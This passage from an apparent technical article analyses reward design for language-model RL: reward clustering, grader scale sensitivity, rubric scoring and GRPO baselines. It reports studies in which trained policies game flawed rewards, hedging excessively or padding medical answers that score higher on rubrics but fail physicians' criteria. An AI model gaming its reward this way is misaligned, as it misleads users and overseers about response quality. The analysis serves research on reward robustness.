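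A reward model can be perfect on such a benchmark and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose that the reward rises by $s$ with each step in quality, and that every response also gets an error somewhere between $-s/2$ and $+s/2$. The error is never large enough to reverse the order of two responses that differ in quality. Two equally good responses, however, practically never get the same reward. If every error in that range is equally likely, and $\varepsilon$ is in units of $s$, then for neighboring levels of quality

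$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon),\qquad D(\varepsilon)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2.$$

A larger tolerance filters out more noise but also more real differences. The average of the two measures is highest, at 5/6, when the tolerance is two thirds of a step.

If there are only two levels of quality, a cutoff halfway between them brings both measures to 100%. A cutoff through the middle of one level separates two equally good responses half the time, giving them rewards that differ by a full point instead of a small fraction. The perfect result also requires errors smaller than half a step. With larger errors the levels overlap and no cutoff separates them completely, although the paper proves that a well-placed cutoff still beats the raw reward when the errors are Gaussian.

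### Merging nearby scores

In practice, nobody knows where the cutoffs belong. The paper's algorithm, reward clustering, sets them anew for each set of responses, without training another reward model:

1. Score each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's units on each pass. The standard deviation of the four scores, $\hat\sigma_i$, measures how uncertain the score is.
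2. For every pair of responses, compute the probability that their rewards lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other. If the two scores are $d$ apart and their combined uncertainty is $v=\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}$, this probability is
$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{v}\right).$$
3. Merge responses into clusters so that every pair within a cluster has a probability above a threshold $p^*$.
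4. Order the clusters by their mean reward and give all members of a cluster the same whole number.

Suppose four responses score 0.84, 0.81, 0.30 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 0.03, and that $\Delta=0.1$ and $p^*=0.8$. The top two have a 95% probability of lying within 0.1 of each other, which exceeds $p^*$, so they merge. The rewards become 2, 2, 1 and 0. The gaps between clusters, about 0.5 and 0.3, both become 1, so the rewards preserve the clusters' order but not the distances between them.

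If the uncertainty of each score rises from 0.03 to 0.1, the probability for the top two drops to 51%, and they no longer merge. The formula therefore keeps close scores apart when uncertainty is higher, even though higher uncertainty is a reason to trust the gap between them less. Which scores merge may depend mostly on the choice of $\Delta$. That would fit the paper's finding that more dropout passes did not improve the results. The team chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ is 10 points, so Djokovic and Farah, 18 points apart, would still get different rewards.

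The team tested the algorithm on a subset of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which questions have several right answers. It treated all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in each prompt's scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
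| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every reward model, but it sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. Skywork V1 fell from 99.0 to 74.5 and GRM from 83.3 to 35.3, because some right and wrong answers ended up in the same cluster. A pass/fail cutoff at the median score for each prompt did worse still, lowering discriminative ability to between 66% and 68%, because half the responses pass however many of them are right.

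### Training on clustered rewards

To test whether clustering keeps a policy from learning a bias, the team built reward models with a known flaw. In 80% of the training comparisons for one model, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedged language such as "possibly" and "maybe". Hedging therefore affected the score less than correctness did, but it was easier to learn.

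The policy trained on raw scores at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. On a riddle with the answer "a casino", its response after 112 steps contained "possibly" in nearly every clause. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less, kept its ability to follow instructions, and gave the same short answer at step 112 as at step 64. When only 10% of comparisons were about hedging, the damage from raw scores was milder. Clipping extreme scores, which is simpler than clustering, worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

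A second experiment used the four existing reward models. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from real users, sampling eight responses per prompt. They varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model and tested each policy on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards, with three runs for each type of reward in each comparison. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and never worse by that much.

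But that criterion cannot detect a single failed run. If one of three otherwise equal runs drops by an amount $c$, the average falls by $c/3$, but the standard deviation rises to about $0.58c$. One run with clustered Skywork V2 rewards failed this way on MATH because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Runs with raw rewards failed the same way, and the criterion misses those too. The results reasonably support clustering with these reward models, but they come from one policy model and one algorithm. Clustering also slowed training from 64 to 56 prompts per minute, and the paper warns that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower the policy's peak ability.

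### One judgment on thirteen scales

When the grader is a language model, the scale is part of its prompt, and the choice of numbers can change the grade. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own responses to six benchmarks on thirteen scales. They kept the responses and the rest of the prompt the same, and converted every score to a position between 0 and 100:

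$$S_{\text{norm}}=\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}\times 100.$$

If the scale were only a matter of notation, all thirteen averages would agree. Five of the scales gave these results on mathematics problems (MATH-500), instructions with explicit constraints (IFEval) and open-ended requests (Arena-Hard):

| Scale | MATH-500 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 97.4 |
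| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 89.9 |

Individual scores changed more than the averages did. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the same response's score on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Tasks that call for more judgment were more sensitive to the choice of scale than tasks with checkable answers.

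Part of the cause is the judge's bias toward certain numbers. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 100. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was again 7.0, in 58.5% of cases, but this converts to 80. A pass mark of 85 would accept the first score and reject the second. When the prompt told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the share of MATH-500 scores that were off by more than 10 points on this scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because open-ended requests have no obvious "fully correct" answer.

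Subtracting the group's average removes a shift that affects every response equally, but a shift that affects only some responses changes the advantages. Kim and colleagues also ranked eight models by their average scores on six of the scales, and the ranking was the same each time. This is reassuring for leaderboards, where each average covers hundreds of responses. In training, a group has only a few responses, each with a single score, so errors have far less chance to average out.

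Familiar scales have problems too, not just unusual ranges like 0.74 to 1.48. On the scale from 0 to 5, the judge gave 78.9% of the responses the top score, so two responses drawn at random would both get the maximum about 62% of the time. How much scores change between scales depends on the judge. Between the scales from 0 to 5 and from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of the scores from GPT-5.4 moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model of the kind that is cheap enough to grade every response in a training run. The judges in this study returned only a number and had no rubric, so scores under a detailed rubric may be more stable.

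### Dropping the middle grade

Noise can also concentrate at one level of a scale. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. StepFun first had a judge rate each rubric criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two grades, so StepFun removed the middle grade from the reward. A partially satisfied criterion now counts as 0 if it describes a desirable feature and as 1 if it describes a fault, so a partial fault gets the full penalty.

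Whether this reduces noise depends on where the judges disagree. If a judge wavers between "partially" and "not satisfied" on a desirable feature, the reward used to jump between 0.5 and 0 and now stays at 0. If the judge wavers between "partially" and "fully", the reward used to jump between 0.5 and 1 and now jumps between 0 and 1, which doubles the noise. StepFun reports lower agreement on the middle grade but doesn't say which of its two boundaries causes more of the disagreement. Cole's argument for three grades has the same problem because it relies on stable cutoffs.

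StepFun says that the binary mapping makes the reward more discriminating and speeds up convergence, but its results do not isolate the mapping's effect. They compare the finished model with other research systems and with a version that skipped an earlier stage of training. For its evaluation on the ResearchRubrics benchmark, StepFun kept three grades, graded each criterion three times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random noise and keeps the middle grade, but it triples the amount of grading, which matters much more in training than in evaluation.

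Human raters had similar trouble, and their marks varied widely when they gave each report a single mark from 0 to 10. But a scale from 0 to 3 was too coarse to reflect meaningful differences between reports. StepFun found that people judged more reliably when they compared two reports side by side. Rewards based on rank also rely on comparison.

Yes/no verdicts also contain some noise. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 600 such verdicts by GPT-4o with human judgment. Agreement was 90.9% after weighting the criteria, and the disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. A judge using a binary scale still has to decide how complete a response must be to earn a yes.

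Soft scores worked well in one case from the same study. A small classifier used the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that a response met each criterion. A policy trained on these probabilities scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for one trained on yes/no verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge. The judges also differed in size and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the finer scale. A classifier on the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but the policy trained on its scores reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that its scores bunched at the extremes, which left less variation within each group.

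### Partial credit for the wrong thing

A continuous reward can also precisely measure something other than quality. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K problems with four rewards. The "hard" reward gave 1 point for the exact answer and a small bonus, for example 0.2, for the required format, with the total capped at 1. The continuous reward combined four measures: closeness to the right answer, how predictable the text was to a language model, signs of good reasoning (length, words that introduce steps, and mathematical symbols), and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Two hybrid rewards shifted gradually from one of these to the other during training.

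The hard reward led to 40% correct answers, both hybrids to 33%, and the continuous reward to 28%. Under the continuous reward, the policy quickly improved on the easier measures, such as predictability, but had difficulty becoming more accurate. In arithmetic, closeness to the right answer is also a poor guide to the quality of a response. If the answer is 100, a response of 98 earns at least 98% of the points for closeness, although its method may be entirely wrong. The continuous reward for screen clicks had a similar weakness, since a near miss scored almost as much as a hit.

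The experiment is very small. Sahoo trained each policy once, for 200 steps, and tested it on 100 problems. The 12-point gap between the hard and the continuous reward is about 1.8 standard errors, and the 7-point gap to the hybrids is about one. Sahoo claims in the abstract that hybrids improve speed and stability over both alternatives, but the paper's results do not support this. The continuous reward was the most stable by the paper's measure, and one of the hybrids was the least stable. Sahoo also changed both the number of reward levels and what the reward measures, so the experiment is better evidence against these particular measures than against fine scales in general.

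A rubric can offer similarly easy points even when every criterion is sensible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this in medical advice. Under a weighted sum, points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. A reminder to drink enough water can earn as much as the right decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is far easier to write. The rubric for the July question has the same weakness, since a response that leaves out the tilt can still earn half the points.

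The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind of score that training aims to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral. Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

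The team found this incentive before any training by editing the model's responses to 300 medical cases and regrading them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so the loss for deleting the key advice was no larger than the noise.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A group earns its points only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and the criteria are independent, the gain in expected reward from raising $p_i$ is

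$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell}W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\ne i}p_j,$$

where $I_k$ is the group that contains the criterion and $W_k$ is the group's total weight. Suppose a rubric has nine equally weighted criteria in three groups of three. Under a plain sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 1/9, or 0.11. Under the grouped reward, it adds 0.003 on average if the policy meets each of the other two in the group 10% of the time, and 0.30 if it meets each of them 95% of the time. Isolated easy points become nearly worthless, while the last missing piece of a group becomes valuable.

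Several variants help to separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of the sum:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
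| ProRubric, four levels per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, one group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Partial credit within a group did no measurable harm, since the versions of ProRubric with two and four levels per group differed by less than the variation between runs. A single overall score, which can also be a graded reward, did about as well as the groups. The weak results came from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points. Shorter responses barely helped, so length alone does not explain those results.

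The version with one group for everything is close to pass/fail grading of the whole response. About two thirds of its groups of sampled responses had uniform rewards, yet it matched the other versions on appropriateness and lost only 1.5 points of coverage. Having fewer usable groups did less harm here than rewarding the wrong behavior.

None of the trained policies in the table came near the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and its responses grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness with cautious responses that missed most of the detailed requirements. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures, so clinicians might find a larger or smaller decline. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical responses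 to the weighted-sum policy's, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

StepFun noticed a similar pattern in research reports. Earlier versions of its model scored well on a rubric benchmark, but human readers found that they piled up fragments of information instead of analyzing them. The problem does not appear in every domain, though. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue on a common set of prompts, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper suggests that policies trained for writing may work extra material into the text instead of appending it, but does not establish the cause.

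## What subtracting the group average removes

Once the grader has returned its scores, GRPO subtracts their average, and the update no longer depends on how good the group was as a whole. Take one group of three responses with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The averages are 0.2 and 0.8, so both groups get advantages of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a group never has any effect, because the average $\bar r$ rises by the same amount:

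$$(r_i+c)-(\bar r+c)=r_i-\bar r.$$

If the pass mark is 0.5, every response in the first group fails and every response in the second passes. In each group, the update still raises the probability of the best response and lowers that of the worst. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the difference between the groups, since both have the same spread.

### Two failures with positive advantages

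Suppose a grader deducts points for faults and gives four failed answers −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. Subtracting their average of −0.85 gives advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, so the update makes the last two answers more likely even though they failed. This looks like a mistake, and CoRPO, a variant of GRPO, is designed to prevent it by keeping the baseline from falling below a pass mark.

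Whether it is a mistake depends on what else the policy might have written. Start with a policy that can write only these four answers, each with probability 1/4. Each answer has its own adjustable number, a logit, and the softmax function turns the four logits into probabilities. Now train without any baseline, so that every answer the policy samples gets a negative push. Sampling the −0.7 answer lowers its own logit by 0.7 × 3/4, or 0.525. But sampling one of the other three raises it, by 0.25, 0.225 or 0.2, because the probability that one answer loses has to go to the rest. The average change is

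$$\tfrac14(-0.525+0.25+0.225+0.2)=+0.0375.$$

The same sum gives +0.0125 for the −0.8 answer, −0.0125 for the −0.9 answer and −0.0375 for the −1.0 answer. The two better failures gain even without subtracting an average. The positive advantages are correct here because training aims to maximize average reward, and when all the answers are failures, that average rises as probability moves from the worse ones to the better ones.

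### The average direction survives

The same holds for any policy. Write $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. By the argument that Lambert gives, $s_i$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so a baseline that does not depend on response $i$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The group average includes $r_i$ itself, but separating that reward from the others gives

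$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

The policy samples its responses independently, so each of the other rewards is a legitimate baseline for response $i$, and its term averages to zero. For a given prompt with expected reward $J$, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i\big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}[r_i\,s_i]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

Including a response's own reward in the group average shortens the average step by a quarter in groups of four and by an eighth in groups of eight, but does not change the step's direction.

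Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, warn that a baseline that depends on the response biases the gradient and can lead to a worse policy. This is true in general, and it matters for their algorithm, which predicts the baseline from the model's internal states as it writes a response. They therefore sample two responses per prompt and use each one's states to set the baseline for the other. With the plain group average, the dependence only reduces the step size. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, call the group average's bias negligible and of order $1/N$ for $N$ responses, which fits the formula.

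### When a small group misses the successes

The result holds for an average over infinitely many groups, but a training run has only a few per prompt. Suppose the policy from the example also succeeds 10% of the time, with a score of +1, and the four failures share the other 90% equally. The expected reward is then −0.665. All four failures score below that, so the ideal update pushes them all down, the −0.7 answer by only 0.035.

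In a group of four that includes a −0.7 answer, the other three answers are all failures with probability 73%. Their average reward is then about −0.85, and the −0.7 answer gets a leave-one-out advantage of +0.15 on average. With probability 27%, at least one of the other three is a success, and the advantage averages −0.53. Weighted by probability, the two cases average −0.035, exactly the ideal value. But most groups push the −0.7 answer, the best failure, in the wrong direction, and a minority of groups offset this with much larger pushes the other way.

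The ideal update also depends on the pass rate. Below a pass rate of about 8%, the expected reward in this example is lower than −0.7, so even the ideal update makes the best failure more likely. Reinforcing a failure is therefore a sampling error on some prompts and the intended result on others, and the four scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### How the level of the baseline affects learning

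Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that the level of the baseline matters even when the variance of the updates stays the same. Researchers had long judged baselines mainly by how much they reduced this variance. The paper used bandits, problems in which the policy chooses among a few fixed actions with fixed rewards. In one, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with only a 0.6% probability of choosing the best. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance value give the same variance.

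In 15 runs with the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single action, sometimes the one with a reward of 0.7. In 15 runs with the higher baseline, it always ended at the best action, though progress could be slower. A low baseline gives almost any action a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it happened to try, while a high baseline gives most actions a negative advantage, so the policy keeps trying others. The minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the 0.7 action, and the paper proves that with a baseline of larger variance, the policy always reaches the best action in this problem.

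In a simpler case, similar to the example of the failed answers, two actions give rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline is fixed at −1, so the action with reward 0 gets an advantage of +1 each time the policy tries it. Out of 100 runs, 5, 14 or 22 got stuck on that action, depending on the step size.

Unlike a fixed low baseline, a group average rises with the policy's results. If the −0.7 answer takes over, the average approaches −0.7 and the answer's advantage shrinks to zero, whereas a baseline of −1 would keep giving it +0.3. As the advantage shrinks, so do the updates that favor the answer. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that without a baseline, a run of bad luck can make one action dominate so fast that the policy may never sample another. When the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, the probability of the other actions shrinks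 no faster than in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps.

That rate is exactly the borderline. If the other actions have a total probability of $1/k$ at step $k$, starting from $k=2$, the chance of never sampling one of them is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)=\frac1n,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If their probability is $1/k^2$ instead, the chance never falls below one half. Mei and colleagues also show that the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the baseline works here.

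Both papers' proofs of failure concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each push by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions produce very large pushes. GRPO does not divide by this probability, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favorable result for the ordinary gradient on the two-action problem. Even a policy that eventually succeeds may not do so within a training run of a few hundred steps. In one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, with noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 88% on the second-best of 20 actions and took about 8 million steps to switch to the best one.

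Variance still matters for long responses. Li and colleagues observed training runs collapse after surges in gradient size, and traced the surges to high variance. Their method still computes the baseline from the group, but gives more weight to rewards from responses with large gradients and recomputes the weights at every token. With groups of four responses, it matched the performance of groups of 32.

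### Groups that contain both passes and failures

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to contradict the proof above. Their claim is narrower than the title. It concerns pass/fail rewards, and only groups that contain at least one pass and one failure, because uniform groups produce no update. Over all groups, as they state, the group average equals the true pass rate $p$ in expectation. Over the mixed groups alone it is

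$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}.$$

With groups of eight and a pass rate of 2%, the expected average score of a mixed group, one with both correct and wrong answers, is 13.4%. The lowest average a mixed group of eight can have is 1/8, so on any prompt with a pass rate below 12.5%, every mixed group makes the prompt look easier than it is. Easy prompts tend to look harder than they are. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

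Their formulas also give the average advantage of a correct and a wrong response. The table compares the ideal value, reward minus true pass rate, with the averages for groups of eight:

| Pass rate | Response | Ideal | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | correct | +0.98 | +0.86 | +0.86 |
| 2% | wrong | −0.02 | −0.018 | −0.133 |
| 50% | correct | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| 50% | wrong | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
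| 90% | correct | +0.10 | +0.088 | +0.168 |
| 90% | wrong | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

Every value in the column for all groups is 7/8 of the ideal, which is the factor $(G-1)/G$. Correct answers to hard prompts fall short by this same factor, and by no more in mixed groups. A leave-one-out baseline would remove the shortfall. Restricting the average to mixed groups mainly changes the value for the more common outcome. On the hard prompt, a wrong answer in a mixed group gets a penalty more than six times the ideal. But 85% of all groups on that prompt contain only failures and give their wrong answers no penalty. These two errors offset each other, so the average penalty over all groups is still 7/8 of the ideal.

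The direction of the update survives even if the trainer throws the uniform groups away. Let $g$ be the update from one group. It is zero for a uniform group, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=P(\text{mixed})\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}].$$

The average update from mixed groups therefore points the same way as the average from all groups, but is longer. If the trainer replaces each uniform group with a group from another randomly chosen prompt, the average direction over the whole training set also stays the same. If it instead resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the balance between prompts shifts. A prompt with a 2% pass rate then counts 6.7 times as much as it otherwise would, while one with a 50% pass rate counts about the same. All of this applies before any division by the spread.

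Yang and colleagues' correction multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how the group's pass rate compares with a running estimate of the policy's overall pass rate. If one response in eight is correct and the running estimate is 50%, the correct response's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.27 and each wrong response's penalty shrinks from 0.125 to 0.086, ignoring a constant scaling factor. Adding the correction to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scored 47.8 when a fixed reference of 50% replaced the running estimate.

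The gains suggest that extra weight on rare successes helps. They are weaker evidence that it helps by correcting a bias, because the average update direction was already unbiased before the division by the spread of rewards. Multiplying positive and negative advantages by different factors changes that direction, which replaces the goal of maximizing average reward with one that happened to work better.

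### Clipping and shared parameters

The proof assumes that each push is proportional to the reward minus the baseline. Clipping breaks this assumption because it depends on the sign of the advantage. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to prove theorems, sets the clipping limits for the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. Upward pushes on a token stop when its ratio is above 1.28, and downward pushes stop when it is below 0.8.

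The −0.8 answer from the group of failures has an advantage of +0.05 under the group average and −0.8 under a baseline of zero. If an earlier update on the same batch has raised a token's ratio to 1.3, clipping removes the effect of the positive advantage on that token, while the negative one still pushes the token down at full strength. The two baselines then no longer give the same update on average. Clipping cannot act on the first update after sampling, because the ratio starts at 1, and DeepSeekMath avoided the problem by making only one update per batch.

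A language model uses the same parameters for all responses to all prompts, so updates on other responses can raise the ratio of a token whose advantage is negative. Yan and colleagues reason that a ratio above the upper limit always belongs to a response with a positive advantage, which would be true if each response had its own parameters.

Sharing parameters across prompts doesn't affect the proof that the baseline term averages to zero, which holds for any parameters, but it can spread noise from one prompt to others. Suppose that 95% of the policy's responses to a prompt open with a guess, that this habit has its own logit, and that all responses fail with an average score of −0.85. In 81% of groups of four, every response has the habit. Advantages relative to the group average sum to zero, so these groups don't change the habit's logit. With a baseline of zero, each of these groups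 lowers it by 0.17 on average, which also affects other prompts where the policy opens with a guess.

When every sampled response opens with a guess and fails, a baseline that keeps the absolute reward level pushes the policy away from whatever the failures share, including guessing, whether or not it caused them. Subtracting the group average gives no push until the rewards within a group differ. If guessing has nothing to do with the failures, the push from the absolute baseline is pure noise, because the rare responses that don't open with a guess also fail, and pushing them down raises the logit for guessing by just enough to cancel the effect on average. If those responses would have succeeded, the push is the same size but useful, and it comes before the policy has sampled a single success.

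Waiting requires several responses per prompt, and they take up room in the batch. For a batch of $B$ responses with $m$ per prompt, Choi and colleagues split the variance of the update into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac1B\,\Sigma_w+\frac mB\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variance between prompts. Using the same budget on fewer prompts makes the second term larger. They compared one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total fixed and using the same precomputed baselines in both conditions. Eight per prompt consistently gave a higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects.

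### Partial credit that does not lead to correct answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the goal is the highest average reward. With partial credit, the goal is usually a correct answer, and the score for a failure is only a guess at how close it came. The −0.7 answer might be a nearly finished solution, in which case making it more likely should also make correct answers easier to reach. But if it is fluent nonsense, making it more likely raises the policy's score without bringing it closer to solving the problem.

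This can happen even without sampling noise. Suppose the pass rate in the example is 0.1% and the four failures share the rest. The exact gradient on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is about 0.25 × 0.148 for the −0.7 answer and 0.001 × 1.848 for the correct one. The best failure's logit therefore rises 20 times as fast, under every baseline that leaves the average direction unchanged. A pass/fail reward would not favor the best failure over the others, but in 99.6% of groups of four, every answer would get the same reward.

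Subtracting the average removes one safeguard. The grader had marked all four answers as failures, and a rule that used this fact could have avoided reinforcing any of them. After the subtraction, only the differences between their scores remain, so the result depends entirely on whether the partial credit is right.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

Adding 1.7 to each of the four failures' scores gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the advantages stay the same. If these are the scores of four correct proofs that differ in how concise they are, training makes the two lowest-scoring proofs less likely even though they are correct. Yan and colleagues consider this a basic conflict between GRPO and formal mathematics, where a program called Lean conclusively determines whether each proof is correct.

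The paper combines Lean's verdict with other rewards and states that a correct proof gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct proofs in a group average less than the whole group. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose two correct proofs have total rewards of 1.0 and 2.0, and two wrong ones have 0.9 each. The correct proofs average 1.5 and the group averages 1.2, but the correct proof with 1.0 still gets an advantage of −0.2. Correct proofs therefore get negative advantages more often than the paper's condition suggests, because one excellent proof can raise the group average above the reward of a mediocre correct one.

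As with the failures, a negative advantage for a correct answer need not be an error. If every sampled proof is correct, a reward for brevity is supposed to move probability toward the shorter ones. A wrong proof outscoring a correct one is more serious, and changing the baseline cannot fix that, because the fault is in the reward. This was possible in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where Lean's verdict counted +1 or −1 and two further rewards, for brevity and for avoiding repetition, each ranged from −1 to +1 with the same weight. A long, repetitive correct proof could score close to −1 in total, and a short wrong one close to +1. Giving the verdict more than twice the weight of each of the other rewards would have prevented this.

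The method takes the sign of the advantage from Lean and only its size from the other rewards. Let $\hat S$ be a proof's score on the other rewards, rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. A correct proof gets $\hat S$ and a wrong one gets $-(1-\hat S)$. Four wrong proofs with evenly spaced scores therefore get −1, −2/3, −1/3 and 0, so none has a positive advantage. Once the pass rate on a prompt exceeds a threshold, the method goes back to subtracting the ordinary group average, and clumsy correct proofs can again lose probability.

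The team trained an 8-billion-parameter prover in three ways and tested it on MiniF2F, with 244 problems from high-school competitions, and PutnamBench, with 644 from a university competition:

| Training | MiniF2F solved | Tokens per proof | PutnamBench solved | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward, group average | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 | 30,148 |
| Combined reward, group average | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 | 26,216 |
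| Combined reward, sign from Lean | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 | 28,510 |

The combined reward made proofs shorter but somewhat less often correct. With the sign from Lean, the prover solved slightly more problems than under pass/fail and kept part of the reduction in length. The figures are averages over ten runs, but the differences on MiniF2F are about five problems at most. The third version also trained on a larger share of hard problems, 30% against 20%, because the team chose the best mix for each method. Unlike pass/fail training, it can also learn from groups where every proof passes or every proof fails. The combined reward could rank a wrong proof above a correct one, so its weights, rather than the group average, may have reduced correctness in the second version. A run with a heavier weight on Lean's verdict would separate the two explanations.

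## What dividing by the group's spread distorts

Subtracting the group's average leaves the gaps between rewards intact. GRPO then divides them by the group's standard deviation, and after that step the advantages no longer show how large the gaps were. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give an example with two groups of three responses. One group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both average 0.5, and their standard deviations are

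$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+0^2+0.5^2}{3}}\approx 0.408\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2+0^2+0.05^2}{3}}\approx 0.041.$$

After the division, both groups have advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update is equally strong for both. Yet the worst response in the first group might be useless and the best flawless, while all three in the second might be equally good and differ in score only because of judge noise.

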